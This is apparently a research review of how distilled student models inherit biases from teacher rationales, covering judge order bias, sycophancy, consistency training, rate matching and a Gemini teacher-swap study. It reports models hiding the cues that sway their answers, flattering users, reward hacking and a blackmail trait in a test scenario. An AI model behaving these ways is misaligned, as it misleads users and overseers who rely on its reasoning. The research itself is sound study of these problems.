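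### Judge models trained on GPT-4's verdicts

Researchers can use models that act as judges to test whether students inherit a teacher's biases from training data that includes its written explanations. A judge reads two answers to a question and decides which is better, so the order of the answers could influence its decision. Many developers fine-tune small judges on verdicts and explanations from GPT-4.

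*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong order preferences in all the judges it tested, including GPT-4, and most of them favoured the first answer. The preference varies among current models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second of two summaries, GPT-4o-mini moderately favoured it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference.

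Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained judge models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on GPT-4's scores and reasons, then showed them each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how often each judge gave consistent verdicts, and how often it favoured whichever answer came first or second.

| Judge | Consistent | Favours first | Favours second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, the teacher | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.1% |
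| 7B, 3,500 examples | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| 7B, 100,000 examples | 82.6% | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| 33B, 3,500 examples | 85.2% | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| 33B, 100,000 examples | 87.9% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| 7B, 3,500 examples, with swapped copies | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| 7B, 3,500 examples, explanation before scores | 74.4% | 15.1% | 10.6% |

GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second answer on these pairs, while its students leaned towards the first, so they can't have inherited that preference by copying GPT-4's verdicts. The students' preference weakened with more training data and in larger models, so training on those verdicts seems to have gradually replaced a preference from elsewhere. It may have come from the original model, but there is no baseline to confirm this because, before training, the 13-billion-parameter version failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions.

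In most of these runs, the judge wrote its scores before its reasons, so the reasons could not affect the scores. Writing the reasons first cut the lean towards the first answer from 13.1 points to 4.5 but hardly changed consistency. Order still swayed the judge on about a quarter of the pairs, sometimes towards the first answer and sometimes towards the second. *Judging the Judges* (2026) similarly reports that larger models had a negligible average order preference on controlled pairs, although some verdicts still reversed when the order changed. An inheritance study that reported only the average lean would miss these order effects.

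Zhu and colleagues also added copies of the training examples with the answers and GPT-4's scores swapped, which raised consistency by 5.4 points. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports that the same method did not significantly improve another judge's consistency, though its accuracy rose.

### A bias carried by the explanations

There is good evidence that a judge can inherit a different bias, GPT-4's tendency to prefer its own answers, from written explanations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained two copies of Mistral-7B on the same pairs of answers, one with feedback and verdicts from GPT-4 and the other with those from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately worse answer, so a judge that favours GPT-4's writing would often choose wrongly.

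The researchers then repeated the training with only the examples on which both teachers had reached the same verdict. The two training sets therefore had identical verdicts and differed only in the written feedback, which came before the verdict.

| Training questions | Examples kept | Accuracy, GPT-3.5-Turbo as teacher | Accuracy, GPT-4 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | All | 26.9% | 18.2% |
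| AutoJ-pairwise | Same verdict | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection | All | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Preference Collection | Same verdict | 32.0% | 24.7% |

GPT-4's student remained more biased when the verdicts matched, by 5.0 points on one dataset and 7.3 on the other. It was more accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo's student on ordinary benchmarks, so it wasn't simply a worse judge. With matched verdicts, the gap in bias fell from 8.7 points on AutoJ-pairwise but grew slightly on Preference Collection. Liu and colleagues cite a smaller gap as evidence that both verdicts and feedback contribute, but only the AutoJ-pairwise result supports this.

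This study comes closest of the group to the missing experiment. The student, questions and verdicts are the same, and the difference comes from the written text. The bias is also partly unstated, because the feedback attributes the preference to quality, not to who wrote the answer. But the feedback praises features typical of GPT-4's writing, such as depth and extensive citations. The student may have learned to value those features, which a reader could find in the text. The result may not extend to an order preference, which leaves no such recognisable criteria.

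### Does a bias follow the data or the base model?

The judges' preference for the first answer raises the question of how much of a student's bias predates its training on the teacher's output. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) addresses this by swapping fine-tuning data between base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers measured a range of cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement like those found in people. After the swap, models with the same base still had similar patterns of bias, and the fine-tuning data had only a limited effect.

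The cross-tuning result seems to conflict with the results for OLMo, where swapping the chosen and rejected responses moved the same student from 38.1% to 0.6%. The discrepancy probably comes from the data. Blank and colleagues used a method that exaggerates the difference between two teachers. Ordinary instruction datasets may differ little in the biases they would teach, in which case swapping them would have little effect. The cross-tuning result shows that the base model is the main source of variation among typical datasets, but a strongly biased teacher could still matter.

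Fine-tuning can also activate a bias already present in the base model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports that four types of cue acted largely through the same few attention heads, which carry information between parts of the text. These heads already had this role in base models, most of which followed cues in plain text. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant responses, none containing a cue, was enough to activate the heads in chat format. Training on even an unbiased teacher's responses could therefore make a student start following suggestions, which is another reason to compare two students.

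Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found that two forms of sycophancy have different origins. Every base model already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. Giving up an answer merely because the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every later checkpoint.

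They also separated a suggestion's influence from how firmly the model held its answer:

lead = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Later training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so models switched less often even when the push was the same. Distillation could instead shrink the lead. If a student's lead on a question falls from 2 to 1, a push of 1.5 that didn't change its answer before will now change it. The student's bias rate would rise even though the suggestion influences it no more than before. Reporting the push as well as the bias rate would keep readers from mistaking this for inheritance.

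Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and reached a different conclusion about when sycophancy appears. They wrote a moral verdict into the model's previous turn and measured how much more often the model changed it after a user disagreed than after a neutral message. In most lineages, models already gave in to both stated opinions and bare objections before fine-tuning. In OLMo-3-7B, the rate of giving in to an opposing opinion, above the neutral baseline, rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the stage that introduced instruction data. The methods may explain the disagreement, since Huang and Cai's verdicts have only two options, and Yao and colleagues also found that base models gave in more readily on a dataset with two options.

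Although the amount of sycophancy often predates fine-tuning, Huang and Cai found that later training largely determines which questions a model gives in on. They predicted which questions Tülu-3-8B would give in on, using either its own preference-training checkpoint or a model with the same base but different later training. After accounting for behaviour without pressure, using the checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using the other model removed 19%.

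The average rate at which students give in to suggested answers may be too coarse to detect inheritance. Two students could have the same rate even if one gives in on the same questions as its teacher and the other on unrelated ones. A sharper test would check whether the questions on which a student gives in overlap more with its own teacher's than with a different teacher's. This would need no change to the training.

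## Experiments that use rationales to train a bias out

Some researchers train a model to resist a cue, using rationales that a model wrote without seeing it. If this works, rationales written under the cue's influence could presumably make a student more sensitive to it. But this kind of training changes the prompts as well as the rationales, which weakens the inference.

### Clean reasoning for a cued prompt

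Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question step by step, with no cue in the prompt.
2. The researchers add a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. They choose the suggested option at random.
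3. They fine-tune the same model to give its original response to the prompt that now contains the cue.

The loss is the usual one for rationale distillation. Because the suggestion is random, it doesn't help predict a response written without it, so the loss is lowest when the model ignores it. The method needs no answer key, because even a wrong response is an example of what the model would have written without the suggestion.

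The researchers used 10,000 of these pairs, half with rationales and half with only an answer, and added 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. They also trained a control on its own responses to prompts without cues. The table gives bias rates in percentage points on new kinds of question, averaged over eight training runs. The cues always pointed to wrong answers.

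| Cue | Before training | Control | Trained to ignore suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer in the model's earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares beside options | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcomes of bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
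| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training reduced the bias from suggested answers by 86% and the average bias from the other cues by 37%. When the researchers used a single version of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the average bias from the other cues fell by only 20%.

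The exception was answer order, where the trained model did no better than the control. The model judged which of two answers was better, and the researchers counted how often its verdict changed when they swapped the answers. Chua and colleagues suggest that training didn't help because the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. The method's first step also fails here, because the answers always have some order.

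Almost all of the bias that training removed was unstated. The researchers read 1,040 responses whose answers matched a cue. Before training, GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the relevant cases, and it never mentioned most of the other cues. Many of its biased rationales were hard to fault on logic alone. On MMLU, 27.2% of its responses argued coherently for the cued wrong answer before training, and 15.1% did after it.

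### How much the rationales contributed

The control, which had no cue in its training prompts, lowered the bias from suggested answers by 7 points, while the full method lowered it by 20. Both copies trained on responses that the model had written without a cue, so most of the improvement came from pairing those responses with prompts that contained one. A developer who trains on clean rationales with equally clean prompts should therefore expect much less protection.

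The written reasoning also mattered less than the name of the method suggests. When Chua and colleagues trained on answers alone, the average bias rate for the other cues fell to 29.9 points, compared with 26.6 when they included rationales. They measured both rates on responses that contained step-by-step reasoning. Training on answers can thus change how a cue affects a model's rationales, which is further evidence for the direct route. (SCOTT, by contrast, trains a student to follow its rationale, whether or not a cue has influenced it.)

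A full test of inheritance would need another copy of the model, trained on cued prompts paired with the model's own responses to them. If that copy's bias rate stayed near 23 points, as theory predicts, the inheritance formula would give about 20 points, entirely because the other copy improved.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was both teacher and student in the previous experiment. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore suggested answers, using clean responses from either the model itself or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo responses gave worse results for every model, except for a tie on sycophancy for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers attribute this to GPT-3.5 Turbo being a weaker model, so distilling from a stronger teacher might not cause the same loss.

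### When the model stops mentioning the cue

A rationale written without a cue can't mention it, so training a model to write the same text when the cue is present discourages it from mentioning the cue. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way learned to leave the cue out of their rationales even when it still changed their answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely mentioned cues, so the training had few mentions to remove, but recent reasoning models mention them much more often.

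Their alternative, *rate matching*, uses reinforcement learning and rewards only the answer. The model responds to each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Let p₁ be the share of responses that give the cued answer when the cue is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. T is 1 for a response that gives the cued answer and 0 for any other. Each response to the cued prompt then earns:

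reward = −(p₁ − p₀) × (T − p₁)

Suppose the model gives the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response with the cued answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. Training therefore makes the cued answer less common until the two rates match. Rationales that reach the same answer get the same reward, whether or not they mention the cue.

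The researchers compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. The training cue was an argument for a wrong option, presented as something the user had read. They then tested the models on very hard multiple-choice questions with six kinds of cue from the table above: the same kind of argument, a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact about one option, a planted earlier answer, black squares, and worked examples with wrong answers.

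For the training cue, training on clean responses reduced switches to the cued answer more than rate matching did. For the other five cues, the two methods gave similar reductions in Llama. In GPT OSS, only rate matching lowered the average, because training on clean responses made the model more likely to follow earlier answers planted as its own.

The methods differed more in how they affected mentions of the cue. Among responses that switched to the cued answer, training on clean responses substantially lowered the mention rate in both models, both for the training cue and on average for the other five. Controls trained without cues showed no such drop. Rate matching did not significantly lower the mention rate for any of the other five cues. In GPT OSS, it lowered the rate for the training cue but raised the average for the others.

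Chance could explain part of the drop. Without a cue, the models answered only 10% to 18% of the questions correctly, so some switches were probably random. Once training removes many of the switches that a cue causes, random switches make up a larger share of those left, and their rationales are less likely to mention the cue. Chance can't be the main explanation for Llama's results on the other five cues, though, because rate matching reduced switches by a similar amount without the same drop in mentions.

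Training on clean responses could lower a student's bias rate while increasing its unstated bias. Suppose that before training, a student switches to the cued answer on 40 questions and mentions the cue on 20 of them. If after training it switches on 25 and never mentions the cue, its total bias has fallen, but the number of switches where it doesn't mention the cue has risen from 20 to 25.

Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, while the other method needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. However, rate matching used far more computing power per question, because those 64 questions required 16,384 responses. It also trains the student on its own attempts, so a developer could use it to repair a student after distillation but not to clean a teacher's rationales.

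### Helpful suggestions and suggestions in new places

A model trained to resist suggestions may also resist correct ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared both of these methods with two that train a model's internal activity to be the same with and without a cue. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions preceded by suggestions, and the models answered with a single letter and no rationale.

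All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but also made them follow correct ones less often, by about as much. On questions that the models got wrong without help, the drop for correct suggestions differed from the drop for wrong ones by −2 to +7 percentage points. This result follows from the training objectives, all of which a model can satisfy by ignoring suggestions. In addition, about 80% of the training suggestions were wrong.

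A student model is right to ignore a suggestion that carries no information. But real users often know something about what they ask, and a student that gives their views no weight will sometimes miss a correction. A developer has to decide which of these cases the training prompts should represent.

The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, the two methods based on internal activity removed less than a tenth of the switches to wrong answers. After training on its own clean responses, Llama followed these suggestions more often than it had before. Chua and colleagues had varied the suggestion's location in their training data, which may have avoided some of this problem.

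Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well when the cue is absent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that such methods reliably reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but made sycophancy worse. The paper suggests that sycophancy is more consistent across models and prompts, so training for consistency preserves it. If a teacher flatters users even when prompts are neutral, removing the known cues will not produce clean rationales.

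### Instructions that only the teacher saw

A developer can also tell the teacher to avoid a bias and then leave that instruction out of the student's prompts. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (ICML 2026) describes a version of this in which one model is both teacher and student. The model writes responses under a prompt that discourages a misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. This is the reverse of the prompt swap that taught GPT-4o-mini to game tests.

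In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base for three rounds, rewarding both good and sycophantic responses. Normally, this would teach the model to be sycophantic. Recontextualization kept sycophancy down, while response quality stayed about the same as with standard training. In one version, the model wrote its responses under an instruction to give a balanced perspective and avoid catering too much to users' beliefs. This shows that a prompt can affect what a model learns even when the reward favours the bias. But a judge model scored sycophancy in chat responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would resist a wrong answer suggested by a user.

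Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, provide a closer match to rationale distillation, with a separate teacher and written reasoning. They studied confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In their game, a model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as "all even". It then alternates between guessing the rule and testing new sets of three numbers. A model with strong confirmation bias mostly tests numbers that fit its current guess. The researchers measured this with a ratio:

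test ratio = tests that contradict the current guess ÷ tests that fit it

The researchers prompted the teacher to pick a feature of the example and then test numbers that had the opposite feature. They removed this instruction and trained students on the teacher's reasoning and tests, including those from games in which the teacher never found the rule. The table shows results on new rules, with no special instruction in the prompt.

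| Student | Teacher | Rules found | Test ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, with the instruction | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, no instruction | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with the instruction | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, with the instruction | 64% | 0.33 |

The two students of Qwen3-32B are nearly matched, because only the teacher's prompt differed. The instruction raised the teacher's own test ratio by 0.40, from 0.14 to 0.54, and the two students' ratios differed by 0.16. About 40% of the instruction's effect therefore reappeared in a student that was never given it. This estimate is rough, because it rests on 80 games per model and the teacher's games also unfolded differently under the two prompts.

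With this bias, the model favours its own first guess without any external cue, which is close to the habit of arguing towards a conclusion already chosen. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a teacher's reasoning can weaken that habit in a student. It is weaker evidence about unstated influences, because a teacher that follows the instruction probably discusses testing opposites openly in its reasoning.

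Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. In a game about which objects switch on a machine, the success rate of the Qwen3-32B student rose from 57% to 77%, though the 8B students did not improve significantly. When told after each wrong answer to try again, the 8B model trained on its own instructed reasoning eventually solved 60% of a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, compared with 33% for the untrained model. Because it was never challenged on a right answer, it might also give up right answers when a user objects, which would make it more sycophantic.

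### Does a debiased teacher produce a debiased student?

A developer might instead remove the teacher's bias first and then distil from it. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested this with older models that classify text and images. The biases were shortcuts learned from the data, such as recognising a water bird by the water behind it. The researchers trained teachers with eight methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, then trained smaller students to match the teachers' probabilities.

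The students were generally more biased than their teachers. On average, their accuracy was 5.1 points lower on ordinary tests and 7.3 points lower on tests where the shortcut fails. Using a teacher also brought little benefit, since students that learned directly from the data with the same debiasing methods did about as well when the shortcut failed.

These results come from the October 2025 version of the paper, where the researchers conclude that distillation undermines debiasing overall. In their ICML 2025 abstract, also titled *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, they emphasized the exceptions more, stating that debiasing transfers effectively between models of similar size. The later version also reports better transfer between such models, so the two differ mainly in emphasis.

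The students wrote no rationales, so the experiment can't show what would happen in rationale distillation. But the training data still contained the shortcuts, and a small student could learn them again even from a less biased teacher. That risk would also apply to rationale distillation. Of the three remedies that Cheng and colleagues tried, improving the data worked best, reducing the loss from 7.3 points to 5.4.

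Suggested answers could cause the same problem. If users are right more often than chance, their suggestions help predict even an unbiased teacher's answers, and the student can learn to follow the suggestions. Because the teacher is already unbiased, the developer would have to change the prompts, for instance by adding random suggestions.

### What a developer can do

The simplest precaution is to remove known cues from the prompts before the teacher writes its rationales. This prevents those cues from influencing the text, but the teacher may still have preferences that don't depend on them. It also can't remove cues that nobody has thought of, such as the formal tone that favoured some loan applications.

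The developer can then add random suggestions to the student's prompts, varying their wording and location. Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest this protects the student far better than clean prompts do. However, the student may also ignore helpful suggestions and stop mentioning the ones that still sway it. Including some rationales that mention a suggestion and explain why it is wrong might help with the second problem, but none of these experiments tried it.

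For multiple-choice questions, the developer should also shuffle the options again after the teacher has answered, though the rationales may still contain traces of the original order. Rate matching might help here because it doesn't require a prompt without the cue. It could instead move the model's answers towards their average over several orders. Imran and colleagues did not test option order, so this use is unproven.

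Finally, the developer should test the student on the same questions with and without each cue, before and after training. The tests should include right and wrong suggestions in several parts of the prompt, and the developer should record how often the rationales mention the suggestions. The tests also need enough questions to limit differences due to chance. If two students both switch to the cued answer 30% of the time, their measured rates will typically differ by chance by about 6 points on 100 questions each, and by under 3 points on 600. Even a large test covers only the cues it includes, and without a comparison student it can't show whether a bias came from the teacher.

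## Comparisons of released models and production training pipelines

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, the six students that DeepSeek trained on R1's text, and Qwen and Llama models like the ones the students started from. The students trained on about 800,000 samples, far more than most controlled experiments use. But DeepSeek did not release a second set of students trained on another teacher's answers to the same questions. Comparing the released models can therefore show how a student differs from its teacher and its starting model, but not how much it inherited from the teacher.

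### Suggested answers and answer order

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with its 70-billion-parameter student and with Llama 3.3 70B, the student's starting model. In one test, the models judged which of two answers was better after reading a false claim that most people preferred the worse one. Because there were only two answers, the drop in accuracy equals the bias rate. In another test, the models answered factual questions with ten options, each question shown with a statement that lent authority to a wrong option. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over four sets of questions.

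| Cue | Llama 3.3 70B | Student | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion, two answers | 36.5 | 27.8 | 20.5 |
| Authority, ten options | 13.8 | 19.8 | 11.3 |

When the cue was majority opinion, the student was harder to sway than its starting model but easier than its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, as it would be if it had inherited some of the teacher's resistance. When the cue was authority, the student was easier to sway than either model, which copying the teacher would not explain. The measurements are also noisy. On one of the sets with two answers, the student's accuracy without any cue was 65% in one test and 83% in another.

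The results for answer order were similarly mixed. On one set of paired answers, Llama chose the better answer 90% of the time when it came first and 65% when it came second. DeepSeek-R1 chose the better answer more often when it came second (85%) than when it came first (60%), and so did the student (72% and 61%). On a second set, the student slightly favored the first answer, as Llama did, while DeepSeek-R1 favored the second.

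Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models favour the later answer because their training text puts reasoning first and conclusions last. If so, long rationales from any teacher might produce the same preference. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, favoured the second answer more strongly than DeepSeek-R1 did.

The experiment by Lewis-Lim and colleagues described earlier, which tracked the probability of a cued answer during a rationale, also measured how often models acknowledged the cue. The table shows the share of switches to the cued answer in which the rationale cited the cue as an influence, adjusted for random switches. Each cell gives the figure for commonsense questions, then the figure for graduate-level science questions.

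| Model | Professor's suggestion | Answer in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's Llama-8B student | 34%, 51% | 7%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2%, 11% | 1%, 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1's Qwen-32B student | 33%, 43% | 41%, 17% |
| QwQ-32B | 42%, 41% | 72%, 33% |

The students acknowledged the professor cue far more often than ordinary chat models did. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 59% of the time in Chua and Evans's test, so the students may have learned some of its openness. But when the 8-billion-parameter student followed a metadata cue, it almost never acknowledged the cue, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student did so in 2% of cases or fewer.

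The students may also be open about cues because DeepSeek did not give them the further training on human preferences that developers give chat models. Chua and Evans suspect that such training discourages models from mentioning cues. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest its absence as a reason why the students rely so heavily on their rationales. They did not test DeepSeek-R1 or report how often each model switched its answer, so their results are better evidence of whether students mention cues than of whether they inherit a tendency to follow them.

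Young's test of 12 open-weight models includes two students from a different developer, the OLMo-3 Think models. According to Google DeepMind, they were trained on text from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 switched to the cued answer 41.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 36.8%, compared with 34.0% for the 32B OLMo student and 26.3% for the 7B one. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the larger student acknowledged the cue in 81.0% of switches and the smaller one in 56.9%, a wider gap than between the two teachers. The teachers alone evidently don't determine these rates, though Young notes that both students also went through reinforcement learning, which could have changed them.

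Sycophancy can also develop within a distilled student's rationale. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) gave models conversations in which a user talked about their doubts or personal stake in a topic over several turns, then suggested a wrong answer to a school science question. He restarted the models' rationales from each sentence 20 times to see which sentences changed the outcome. In DeepSeek-R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student, 87% of the rationales that ended in agreement with the user contained a sentence that lowered the chance of a right answer by at least 50 percentage points. The word "user" appeared ten times as often in these sentences as in those that committed the model to a right answer, so a reader could have noticed part of the influence.

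Agreement built up gradually in all four models he tested. The developer of one of them, Falcon-H1R-7B, trained it with reinforcement learning and not on DeepSeek-R1's text. The gradual build-up is therefore not evidence that a model inherited this pattern from DeepSeek-R1.

### What else changes between a student and its starting model

Whether distillation seems to have created a bias can depend on which model the student is compared with. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested how often models accept a wrong answer at the end of reasoning that the researchers supply. DeepSeek-R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student accepted it in 98 of 100 cases. Qwen2.5-7B accepted it 90% of the time before instruction training and 59% of the time afterwards. The student's rate is therefore 39 percentage points higher than the instruction-trained version's, but only 8 points higher than the earlier version's.

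DeepSeek built this student on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, so neither version is the right baseline. The 1.5-billion-parameter student also started from a mathematics model. Comparing either student with an ordinary Qwen chat model therefore cannot separate the effects of DeepSeek-R1's text from those of earlier training in mathematics or of training that only the chat model received.

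The training data differs too. Training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics and coding problems could change how a student responds to suggestions, regardless of who wrote the solutions. The students also trained for longer than their starting models, and the earlier comparison of QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5 suggests that further training can change which unstated biases a model has, even without a new teacher.

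Comparisons of released models are still a good source of hypotheses. Li and Goyal noticed that released students of DeepSeek-R1 recovered from misleading passages less often than those of QwQ-32B and Qwen3. This led them to run the controlled experiment described earlier, in which one teacher passed on this weakness.

### Stereotypes rise, but a match with human effort falls

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with chat models of the same size and family. They asked each model to agree or disagree with statements, and a judge model labelled the responses that endorsed a stereotype. Under a neutral system prompt, distilled students endorsed a stereotype in 10.50% of responses and the chat models in 4.91%. When the system prompt encouraged bias without naming a group, the rates were 8.75% and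 1.82%. The difference in toxic language under the neutral prompt was much smaller, with rates of 20.28% for the students and 17.72% for the chat models.

The researchers suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biased associations, but they did not test the teacher, so its own rate could be lower than its students'. Models trained by reinforcement learning had an even higher rate of stereotyping, 14.40%. However, the developers of one of those models, DeepScaleR, built it on DeepSeek-R1's smallest student, so the result is not clear evidence that a high rate can arise without a teacher. Models fine-tuned on written reasoning traces, a method very close to rationale distillation, had a rate of 4.46%, slightly below the chat models'.

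*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) also reports that DeepSeek-R1's students answered questions about social groups more accurately than chat models but remained biased. This kind of stereotyping is a fixed preference, or close to one. Readers can usually see it in the response, and a student could have it without being more easily swayed by a suggested answer.

Some of a teacher's traits do not pass to its students. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied whether models write more on problems that take people longer to solve. They tested 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six students and six related chat models. For each model, they calculated the correlation between the length of its reasoning and people's response times on arithmetic, logic and similar problems.

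| Models | Average correlation with people's response times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six chat models, before distillation | 0.53 |
| Six students | 0.34 |

The students were more accurate than the chat models (90.0% vs. 85.7%), but their effort matched the problems' difficulty for humans less closely. They also did not become more like their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, in which problems they wrote most about. Within each task, the correlation with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lengths was 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for the chat models, a difference that could be due to chance.

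Hu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on text teaches a student to write at length but not when to, because every token counts equally in the loss. Their comparison shares some confounds with the others. The two smallest students are again paired with chat versions of mathematics models, and the researchers counted only the thinking section for students but the whole response for chat models. DeepSeek also trained the students mostly on mathematics and code, while many test problems were puzzles about logic or everyday causes.

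Even so, the result is a useful counterexample. A student can copy the style of individual rationales and still miss a pattern across many of them, at least on problems unlike its training data. The way a model's effort varies between problems is one such pattern, and its response to a cue is another.

### Swapping teachers in a Gemini training run

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team avoided most of these confounds in a 2026 research update by changing the teacher and keeping everything else the same. The team wanted to know why filtering fine-tuning data often fails to remove unwanted behaviour. It studied three traits that the company's Gemini 3 Flash shows after fine-tuning:

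- *Date confusion*: doubting that the year is really 2026 when summarising documents dated 2026.
- *Blackmail*: threatening someone in a contrived test scenario.
- *Negative emotion*: expressing distress when a user repeatedly says that its answers are wrong.

The student was Gemini 3 Flash before any fine-tuning. The team took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo-3's fine-tuning data and trained a separate copy of the student on each of four sets of responses to them. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others.

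Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not in the one trained on the original OLMo responses. Across Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi and GLM, teachers that showed more of these two traits generally had students that showed more of them too, though students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. Negative emotion fell when the team switched to OLMo's prompts, and it hardly depended on the teacher.

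For the first two traits, this is close to the comparison in the inheritance formula. The evidence also comes from a leading developer's own model, although 10,000 prompts is a small training set by commercial standards.

The team then changed the teacher for only some of the prompts. On 734 of the 10,000 prompts, a response from Gemini or from the OLMo data mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to cause date confusion, and using OLMo's for these and Gemini's for the rest removed it. Swapping the responses to the 540 prompts where either response involved role-play had the same effect on blackmail. But when the team deleted these prompts from the Gemini data and kept the rest, both traits remained almost unchanged.

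### Why deleting the examples did not work

The team began with seven explanations for why filtering fails. The table shows how they fare for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter | Still possible |
| Shared starting weights let hidden signals pass between models | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights |
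| The student learns that it is Gemini and acts on what it read about Gemini in its initial training | Unlikely in its simplest form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The student infers what sort of assistant would write the responses, and adopts that assistant's other traits | Still possible |
| The prompts don't settle how to behave, so the student falls back on its initial training | Ruled out, because the same prompts gave different results with different teachers |
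| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Ruled out for the same reason |
| Initial training fixes the trait permanently | Ruled out, because the OLMo responses removed it |

The two remaining explanations are hard to tell apart. When the team mixed Gemini and OLMo responses at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share. The team considers this mild evidence that the student is inferring a type of assistant, but many weak examples of the trait could produce the same rise.

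Both explanations fit the finding that replacing responses works better than deleting them. Deleting every response that mentions a date leaves the student with no examples of how to treat dates, so it extends whatever it learned from the rest of Gemini's text. Replacing those responses gives it several hundred examples of a model treating dates normally. The experiment doesn't show that the responses that mention dates were the only source of the trait, since the remaining 93% of Gemini's responses were enough to produce it.

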